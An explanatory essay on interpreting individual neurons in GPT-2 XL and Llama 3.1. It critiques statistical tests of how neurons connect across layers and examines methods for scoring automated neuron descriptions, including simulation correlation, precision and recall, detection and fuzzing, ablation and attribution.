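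Pichat and colleagues call their second result "activational dispersion", meaning that taken-tokens don't occupy a narrow range of activation. They averaged the distances in activation between the taken-tokens and subtracted the first quartile of the distances between all core-tokens. The difference was positive in 88 percent of cases in both layers. But an average is nearly always above a first quartile, even for tokens chosen at random. Six random core-tokens would give a positive difference about 99 percent of the time if activations were evenly spread, and about 98 percent if they had a long tail. The reported 88 percent is lower, so the taken-tokens may be closer together in activation than random tokens, the opposite of dispersion.

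The third result, "categorical distancing", is supposed to show that the destination neuron's categories differ from those of its precursors. GPT-4o divided every core into five clusters. In 99.8 percent of 138,367 comparisons, tokens from a precursor's cluster were more similar to each other than to tokens in a destination neuron's cluster. The average difference in similarity was 0.142.

Two neurons with identical cores would pass most of this test. Suppose both have the same five clusters, such as animals, countries, foods, colours and tools. Of the 25 comparisons between their clusters, five pair a cluster with itself and give a difference of zero. The other 20 pair different clusters, such as animals and countries, and will almost always give a negative difference. The test would have been more meaningful if it had matched each precursor cluster with the most similar cluster of the destination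 neuron.

The same paper reports that a precursor's cluster and a destination neuron's cluster share 0.35 tokens on average, and presents this as further evidence that the clusters are distant. The published figures imply that the precursors' clusters have about 16 tokens. Two random clusters of that size would share about 0.005 tokens, so the reported overlap is more than sixty times that amount.

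### Other routes into layer 1

In the two papers from early 2025 and in a later one on polysemy, Pichat and colleagues call priming, attention and phasing causal factors. Precursor neurons do have some causal effect, because their outputs are part of the next layer's input. But a neuron in layer 1 also receives a great deal of input that doesn't come from neurons in layer 0.

Researchers call the 1,600 shared numbers at a position the residual stream. Each block adds its output to them without removing what is already there. When the feed-forward block of layer 1 reads the stream, neuron j's sum is therefore approximately

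z_j = (e_t + p + a_0 + Σ x_i·v_i + a_1) · (g ⊙ w_j)/σ + b

Here e_t is the token's embedding, p is the position embedding, and a_0 and a_1 are the outputs of the attention blocks in layers 0 and 1. Neuron i, one of the 6,400 in layer 0, has activation x_i and output weights v_i. Layer normalization divides by σ, and b collects the constant terms. The group's three factors cover only ten of the 6,400 terms in the sum over i, and nothing outside that sum.

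The embedding matters most for the causal question because it reaches both neurons. A token can be in both cores because its embedding activates each neuron directly. This could explain why strongly connected neurons share more tokens. Suppose precursor A reads the first of two shared numbers and adds a tenth of its activation back to it, and precursor B does the same with the second. The destination neuron reads only the first number, so its connection weight, leaving out normalization, is 0.1 with A and 0 with B.

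A token with the embedding (3, 0) gives A an activation of about 3 and B an activation of 0. The destination neuron receives 3 from the embedding and 0.3 from A. The destination neuron shares the token with A but not with B, so a stronger connection goes together with more shared tokens. But A contributes less than a tenth of the sum, and the token would probably be in the destination neuron's core even without A. One can check from the weights whether real neurons in layer 0 write back in the directions they read from.

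The attention block of layer 1 can also carry the output of a layer 0 neuron from an earlier position to the current one, and the connection weight doesn't include this effect. Neurons can influence attention itself. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* identifies some that control how much an attention head attends to the first token, which in effect switches the head on or off. A precursor with a small connection weight might therefore matter a great deal, though only in certain contexts.

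### What an ablation would add

The simplest next step would be to calculate how much of the sum for each taken-token comes from the embedding, the ten precursors, the other 6,390 neurons and attention. The published weights are enough to calculate the embedding's contribution, apart from normalization, but the others require running the model on text. The group's account would look plausible if the ten precursors supplied 60 percent of the sum for a typical taken-token, but not if they supplied 3 percent.

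Researchers can go further by changing the model and measuring the result. In an ablation, they switch off a neuron, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and run the same texts again. In the kitchen example, switching off the weapons neuron would reduce the sum for "knife" from 1.5 to −0.5, and the token would leave the destination neuron's core. In the example with precursors A and B, switching off A would reduce the sum only from 3.3 to 3.0. Ablation can therefore distinguish these two cases even though their lists of core-tokens look alike.

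For GPT-2 XL, one could switch off all ten precursors of a destination neuron at once and recalculate its 100 core-tokens. Suppose 40 of the original core-tokens were taken-tokens. If 30 of those dropped out but only 5 of the other 60 did, the precursors would clearly be responsible for much of the shared part of the core. If the same proportion of both groups dropped out, the result would not show this. Switching off ten random neurons from layer 0 would serve as one control. A stricter control would be to switch off ten neurons that share as many tokens with the destination neuron as the precursors do, but whose connection weights to it are near zero.

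Whether a neuron is set to zero or to its average matters for neurons that are active almost everywhere, since setting them to zero gives the next layer an input it never normally receives. Removing only the direct contribution, x_i·C_ij/σ, and comparing the result with a full ablation would show how much of the precursor's influence passes through attention and layer normalization. The same test would be useful for precursors with strongly negative connection weights, because switching them off could add tokens to the core that these precursors normally keep out.

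## Testing a description drawn from the activating tokens

A person or a language model describing a neuron has to infer which property the neuron responds to from the tokens that activate it, and several properties can fit the same list of tokens.

Suppose the list for an invented neuron consists of "Monday", "Friday", "March" and "May". Each of these descriptions fits all four tokens, but they differ on tokens outside the list:

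| Description | June | week | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of days and months | yes | no | no |
| Words that can follow "last" | yes | yes | no |
| Capitalised words | yes | no | yes |

A useful test needs inputs on which the plausible descriptions disagree. Recording the neuron's activation on "week" and "London" would help us choose, but "June" wouldn't, because it fits all three descriptions.

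The tokens that activate a real neuron can also fit more than one description. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* compares descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for the same neurons under different prompts. For neuron 541 in layer 5, four prompts produced descriptions about words or tokens ending in "amy". A fifth produced "adjectives related to texture", perhaps because "creamy" and "foamy" fit both descriptions. The texture description was rated 2.6, and the others between 4.2 and 4.6. Testing the neuron on a word like "bigamy", which ends in "amy" but doesn't describe a texture, could help tell the descriptions apart.

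For neuron 674 in layer 42, the description "phrases implying successful achievement or performance" scored 4.6 and "phrases that indicate an evaluation or judgement" scored 4.8. Only the second covers "went badly", which is a judgement but not a success. If none of the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly is a negative judgement, rating how well each description fits those inputs can't show whether the neuron also responds to phrases like "went badly".

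### Predicting activations from a description

Bills and his coauthors tested their 2023 descriptions by using them to predict activations. GPT-4 saw the five excerpts in which a neuron of GPT-2 XL was most active, along with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received only the description and some text, and estimated the activation at each token. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that the score was usually the correlation between the estimates and the recorded activations:

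r = Σ(a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √(Σ(a_i − ā)² · Σ(s_i − s̄)²)

Here a_i is the recorded activation at token i, s_i is the simulator's estimate, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The next table applies this to one invented neuron and three descriptions of it:

| Token | Recorded | "Days" | "Days and weeks" | "Appointments" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| meeting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
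| Monday | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| next | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| week | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Score | | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it doesn't matter that the estimate for "Monday" is twice the recorded value. The description "days" misses one of the two activating tokens, but its score drops only a little because the missed activation is the weaker one. The score for "appointments" drops much more, but only because the text happens to include "meeting".

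According to OpenAI, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about a third of one percent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and the average in layer 10 was 0.147. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent and a score of 0.147 to about 2 percent.

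A score can be low because the description is wrong, because the simulator applies a good description badly, or because the neuron has no short description. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than humans, and Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators had not reached human performance either.

The neurons also seem to have been part of the problem. Bills and his coauthors searched layer 10 for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, that would be easier to explain. They repeatedly described a direction and then adjusted it to raise its score. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5 percent of single neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the search optimised them for the score, but the result still shows that GPT-4 could describe and simulate some units well.

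### Whether five excerpts are enough

Pichat and colleagues object that five excerpts show only a small subcategory of what a neuron responds to. Results from Bills and his coauthors partly counter this objection. They found that GPT-4 wrote better descriptions from strongly activating excerpts than from random ones, and that the descriptions scored at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons.

The comparison with random excerpts is weak, though, because neurons tend to activate rarely and a random excerpt may contain nothing to describe. A mixture of strong and moderate activations would be a better comparison for the top five.

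The high scores don't settle the matter either. OpenAI says that a description scoring 0.8 accounts, according to GPT-4, for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". A description of one subcategory could do that if the strongest test excerpts all came from that subcategory. Bills and his coauthors often added random excerpts to the test, but those may also lack moderate activations. In the earlier toy case, a few random excerpts would probably contain neither "together" nor "gather".

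Two of their baselines come closer to the core-token approach: the token baseline, which uses only the current token, and GPT-4's description of the tokens with the highest average activations. Answering the objection would require comparing token-based and excerpt-based descriptions separately for strong, moderate and weak activations, because the strong ones dominate an overall correlation.

### Precision and recall

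A correlation also doesn't tell us whether a description is too narrow or too broad. Precision and recall measure these two errors separately. If D is the set of tokens that fit the description and E is the neuron's extension, then

precision = |D ∩ E| / |D|

recall = |D ∩ E| / |E|

Precision is the share of the fitting tokens that activate the neuron sufficiently. Recall is the share of the activating tokens that fit the description. Suppose an invented neuron has an extension of 400 tokens, including its 100 core-tokens:

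| | "Days and months" | "Words about time" | "Any token" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that fit | 120 | 1,000 | 50,257 |
| Core-tokens that fit | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Members of the extension that fit | 110 | 380 | 400 |
| Precision | 92% | 38% | 0.8% |
| Recall | 28% | 95% | 100% |

A person who reads only the core-tokens would probably choose "days and months", since it is specific and fits 95 of them. But it misses 290 of the 400 members, including 285 outside the core. Neither precision nor recall is enough by itself, because "any token" has perfect recall and a description that fits only the neuron's strongest token would have perfect precision.

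Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The score is 0.42 for "days and months", 0.54 for "words about time" and 0.02 for "any token". Even so, which of the first two descriptions is better depends on the purpose. "Words about time" gives a better idea of the neuron's range, but a token that fits it probably doesn't activate the neuron.

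Both measures also depend on the membership threshold. If a stricter threshold left 120 members, 100 of them days or months, "days and months" would have precision and recall of 83 percent each. The description and the neuron would not have changed, so a reported precision or recall means little without the threshold.

### Tests that look for counterexamples

Random text seldom exposes a description that is too broad. In its contribution notes, OpenAI credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that GPT-4's descriptions were overly broad. Suppose such a neuron activates at "stop" only after "don't", but its description is "the word 'stop'". If 5 percent of the occurrences of "stop" follow "don't", the description has a precision of 5 percent.

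A test could easily miss this. If "stop" makes up one in 10,000 tokens, a random sample of 320 tokens has only a 3 percent chance of containing it. The strongest excerpts all contain "don't stop", so the simulator would predict the right activations in nearly every test and the description would score highly.

For reasons like this, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall. It considers randomly sampled counterexamples a weak check on precision, and expects the problem to grow as researchers describe rarer and more specific features. The problem is particularly important for sparse autoencoders. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that one published set of these autoencoders, for two Gemma 2 models, has tens of millions of features to describe.

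EleutherAI proposed tests that ask a language model for simpler judgments than predicting the activation at every token. In detection, the model reads a description and several passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are in the right places. Both produce yes-or-no answers, which can be scored by precision and recall. The test is harder if the passages that don't activate the feature do activate similar ones. For the "don't stop" neuron, these could be passages that activate a neuron for "stop" in general.

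Another approach is to have a language model write new examples that fit the description and check whether they activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron activates at "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but the description is "the word 'stop'". Examples such as "bus stop" and "stop the car" would not activate it, which would show that the description is too broad. EleutherAI warns that such a test can miss part of what activates a feature. For this neuron, the model might write only sentences with "don't", leaving "won't" untested.

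Researchers tested an older method of this kind, Summarize and Score (SASC), on cases with known answers. SASC summarises the short phrases that activate a unit most, then measures how much more the unit responds to newly written text that fits the summary than to unrelated text. Atkinson and Feucht report that it recovered 88 percent of the correct descriptions of artificial units, and about 67 percent when its developers added heavy noise or restricted the reference texts. They suspect that the 88 percent figure is somewhat inflated, because the reference texts came from the same dataset as the artificial units.

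Real neurons are harder to describe, and many of ROTATE's channels failed a similar test in 2026. Choi and colleagues improved on a single attempt by having a language model write 20 descriptions of each neuron and keeping the one from which a specially trained simulator best predicted the activations. This probably helps, but the simulator's weaknesses affect which description is chosen, including a bias toward descriptions that do well on the particular texts it is given.

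The problem remains with human judges. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues) criticises crowdsourced evaluations as noisy and costly, and as unreliable because they typically cover only the inputs with the highest activations. A person who sees five passages containing "don't stop" has no more reason than GPT-4 to reject the description "the word 'stop'".

### Checking the best descriptions from 2023

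*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang and coauthors, applied stricter tests to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The descriptions they selected were in the top 0.6 percent by score, but still had high error rates on the "all and only" test.

A description can get a high simulation score and still make many such errors. The score measures how well the description predicts the differences between strong and weak activations in sampled excerpts. The "all and only" standard also covers strings that rarely occur in the sample, and under it, missing a weak activation is as much an error as missing a strong one if both are above the threshold.

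Some of the errors may be due more to the description's wording than to the neuron. Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-scoring descriptions are very vague. For example, two judges could disagree about whether "words related to time" includes "later", "history" or "patient", and so calculate a different precision for the same description and neuron. Huang and coauthors considered restricting descriptions to a more exact subset of English, but suggested that a programming language might be better. A rule such as "the last three letters are 'amy'" can be checked without a judge, but a rule for "phrases that indicate an evaluation" would be much harder to write.

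The other test examined whether the neuron carries the concept to the model's output. Huang and coauthors ran the model on two texts, copied the neuron's activation from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as the description would suggest. Suppose the description is "plural nouns". After "The parent", the model should favour "is". If we copy in the neuron's activation from "The parents" and the model switches to favouring "are", the neuron carries information about whether the noun is plural, and the model uses it.

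In these tests, the neurons had little or no such effect, but the descriptions may still be accurate about what activates them. If fifty neurons encode that a noun is plural, changing one of them may have no visible effect, even though it responds to plural nouns. So a high simulation score is no evidence that a neuron controls the described concept.

### What activates a neuron and what the neuron does

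A description of the activating tokens concerns a neuron's input, but the neuron's effect depends on its output weights and the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. Such a neuron could make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or help it count sentences. The same description would be correct in either case, because the neuron would activate on the same tokens.

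The effect can even be the opposite of what the top tokens suggest, as with the "California" neuron that Davies clamped.

Bills and his coauthors also tried a score based on the model's output. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulator's estimates and measured how much the predictions changed, then compared this with replacing the activations by their average:

ablation score = 1 − D_simulated / D_average

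D measures how far the changed predictions are from the original ones, using the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their probability distributions. If D is 0.002 with the simulated activations and 0.010 with the average activation, the score is 0.8. Calculating this score took a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

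Even a perfect ablation score would show only that the description predicts the activations well enough to preserve the neuron's effect, not what that effect is. Dividing by D_average also hides the size of the effect, so a neuron with little effect can score as well as one with a large effect. Good ablation scores are therefore compatible with the negligible effects that Huang and coauthors found.

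To find neurons by their effects, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes to a particular output. For a pair of inputs such as "The parents" and "The parent", let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other. A neuron's attribution is

(activation on input 1 − activation on input 2) × (change in m per unit of activation)

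They calculated the second factor in a simplified copy of the model, in which the nonlinear steps behave linearly around the given input. They then compared the neurons that mattered with the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, which are separate for positive and negative activations:

| Neuron and sign | Automatic description | What Arora and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, 4140, positive | Words indicating qualities or categories | Active on plural nouns in several languages |
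| Layer 19, 12056, positive | The token "podem" | Active on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese, though less cleanly |
| Layer 19, 12056, negative | Direct references to objects or concepts | Active on plural subjects in English |
| Layer 21, 10677, negative | "And" before a list | Contributes to sums that end in 1 |
| Layer 28, 10436, negative | Years such as 2017 and 1797, in texts about US presidents or history | Contributes to sums that end in 7 |

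The published tables also list each neuron's attribution, such as 0.151 for neuron 12056. This value doesn't measure the quality of the neuron's descriptions.

The descriptions of the plural neurons are a good example of staying too close to the tokens. "Podem" is Portuguese for "they can", so it belongs to the extension, but it relates to the task because it is plural. The mismatch could also arise because Arora and colleagues traced these grammatical circuits in the base model, while the descriptions are for the instruction-tuned version.

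For the sums, they used all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They measured how well each neuron's attribution separated sums ending in a certain digit from the others. Their measure was the probability that the attribution is higher for a random sum ending in that digit than for a random sum that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. Neuron 10677 reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1, and neuron 10436 reached 0.990 for sums ending in 7.

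A search through so many neurons could produce such values by luck, so Arora and colleagues repeated it using remainders after division by numbers other than 10. For numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the values stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6, so the neurons seem to be involved in producing the last digit.

The description of neuron 10436 is partly right, since the years it mentions end in 7, but the texts about presidents drew attention to their subject and away from the digit. The description of neuron 10677 gives no hint of arithmetic. Reading more tokens might have helped with the first neuron, but understanding the second required observing its effect on addition.

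In another case, a neuron's effect fit its description well. The description of neuron 8079 in layer 23 refers to the word "is" in connection with state capitals, which suggested testing the neuron on questions about capitals. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2. In most cases they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

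### Whether single neurons are the right units

Arora and colleagues also tested how many neurons a task requires. They kept the neurons with the highest attributions, replaced the activations of all others with their averages, and calculated

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

Here m_kept is the result with only the chosen neurons, m_all is the result for the intact model, and m_none is the result with every neuron at its average. If these are 3.6, 4.0 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, replacing only the chosen neurons with their averages. This should bring the result close to m_none if the chosen set isn't missing anything important.

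For subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many features. This is strong evidence that neurons can be useful units, because Arora and colleagues intervened on sentence pairs they had not used to choose the neurons. But the attention blocks continued to run, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The sentences also followed a few simple templates.

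Finding a small set of important neurons also doesn't show that each one has a clear meaning. For the question about Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the top answer for five of the six groups. We learn less from this about the other 234 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

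Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that functions can be separate even when no neuron specialises in one of them. Suppose a network represents two quantities, A and B, in two neurons with the activations A + B and A − B. Switching off either neuron damages both quantities. But half the sum of the activations is A and half their difference is B, so setting one of these combinations to zero removes one quantity without affecting the other.

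They tested this in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, after training them on 11 cognitive tasks. For two of the tasks, they looked for parts of the network whose removal would impair one task and spare the other, and measured the separation with an index for which higher values are better:

| Activation function | Single neurons | Perpendicular combinations | Other linear combinations |
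|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

A study of single neurons would have found no separation in the tanh network but most of the separation in the softplus network. Softplus is similar in shape to GELU, which gives some reason to expect specialised neurons in GPT-2's feed-forward blocks. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one pair of tasks in small networks of a different design.

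In the language model part of the study, Saha and colleagues examined different units. They averaged the model's second-to-last-layer representations over all the tokens of a sentence. They then trained one set of combinations to bring together sentences with the same meaning, and another to bring together sentences with the same grammatical structure. Their main test was whether a sentence's nearest neighbours shared the relevant property. This test measures what information the combinations contain, and it is weaker evidence about how the model works than removing them would be.

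The numbers in such a representation aren't feed-forward neurons either. An activation function acts on each feed-forward neuron separately, which favours using neurons individually. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the individual numbers of the feed-forward block's output needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from neurons. A lack of specialisation in a layer's representation is therefore unsurprising and consistent with their results.

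Other evidence also counts against treating each neuron as a natural category. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. The comparison covered every pair of neurons across models, so differences in how the models order their neurons can't explain the low share.

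The neurons that recurred often had a clear interpretation, but most descriptions of GPT-2 neurons probably apply to only one training run. Such a description can still be correct. Another model might represent the same property through a combination of neurons, as with A and B, or might not represent it at all. A second GPT-2 XL would probably lack counterparts to most of the neurons that Pichat and colleagues describe. Their averages over thousands of neurons might still hold, and one could check this without matching neurons between the two models.
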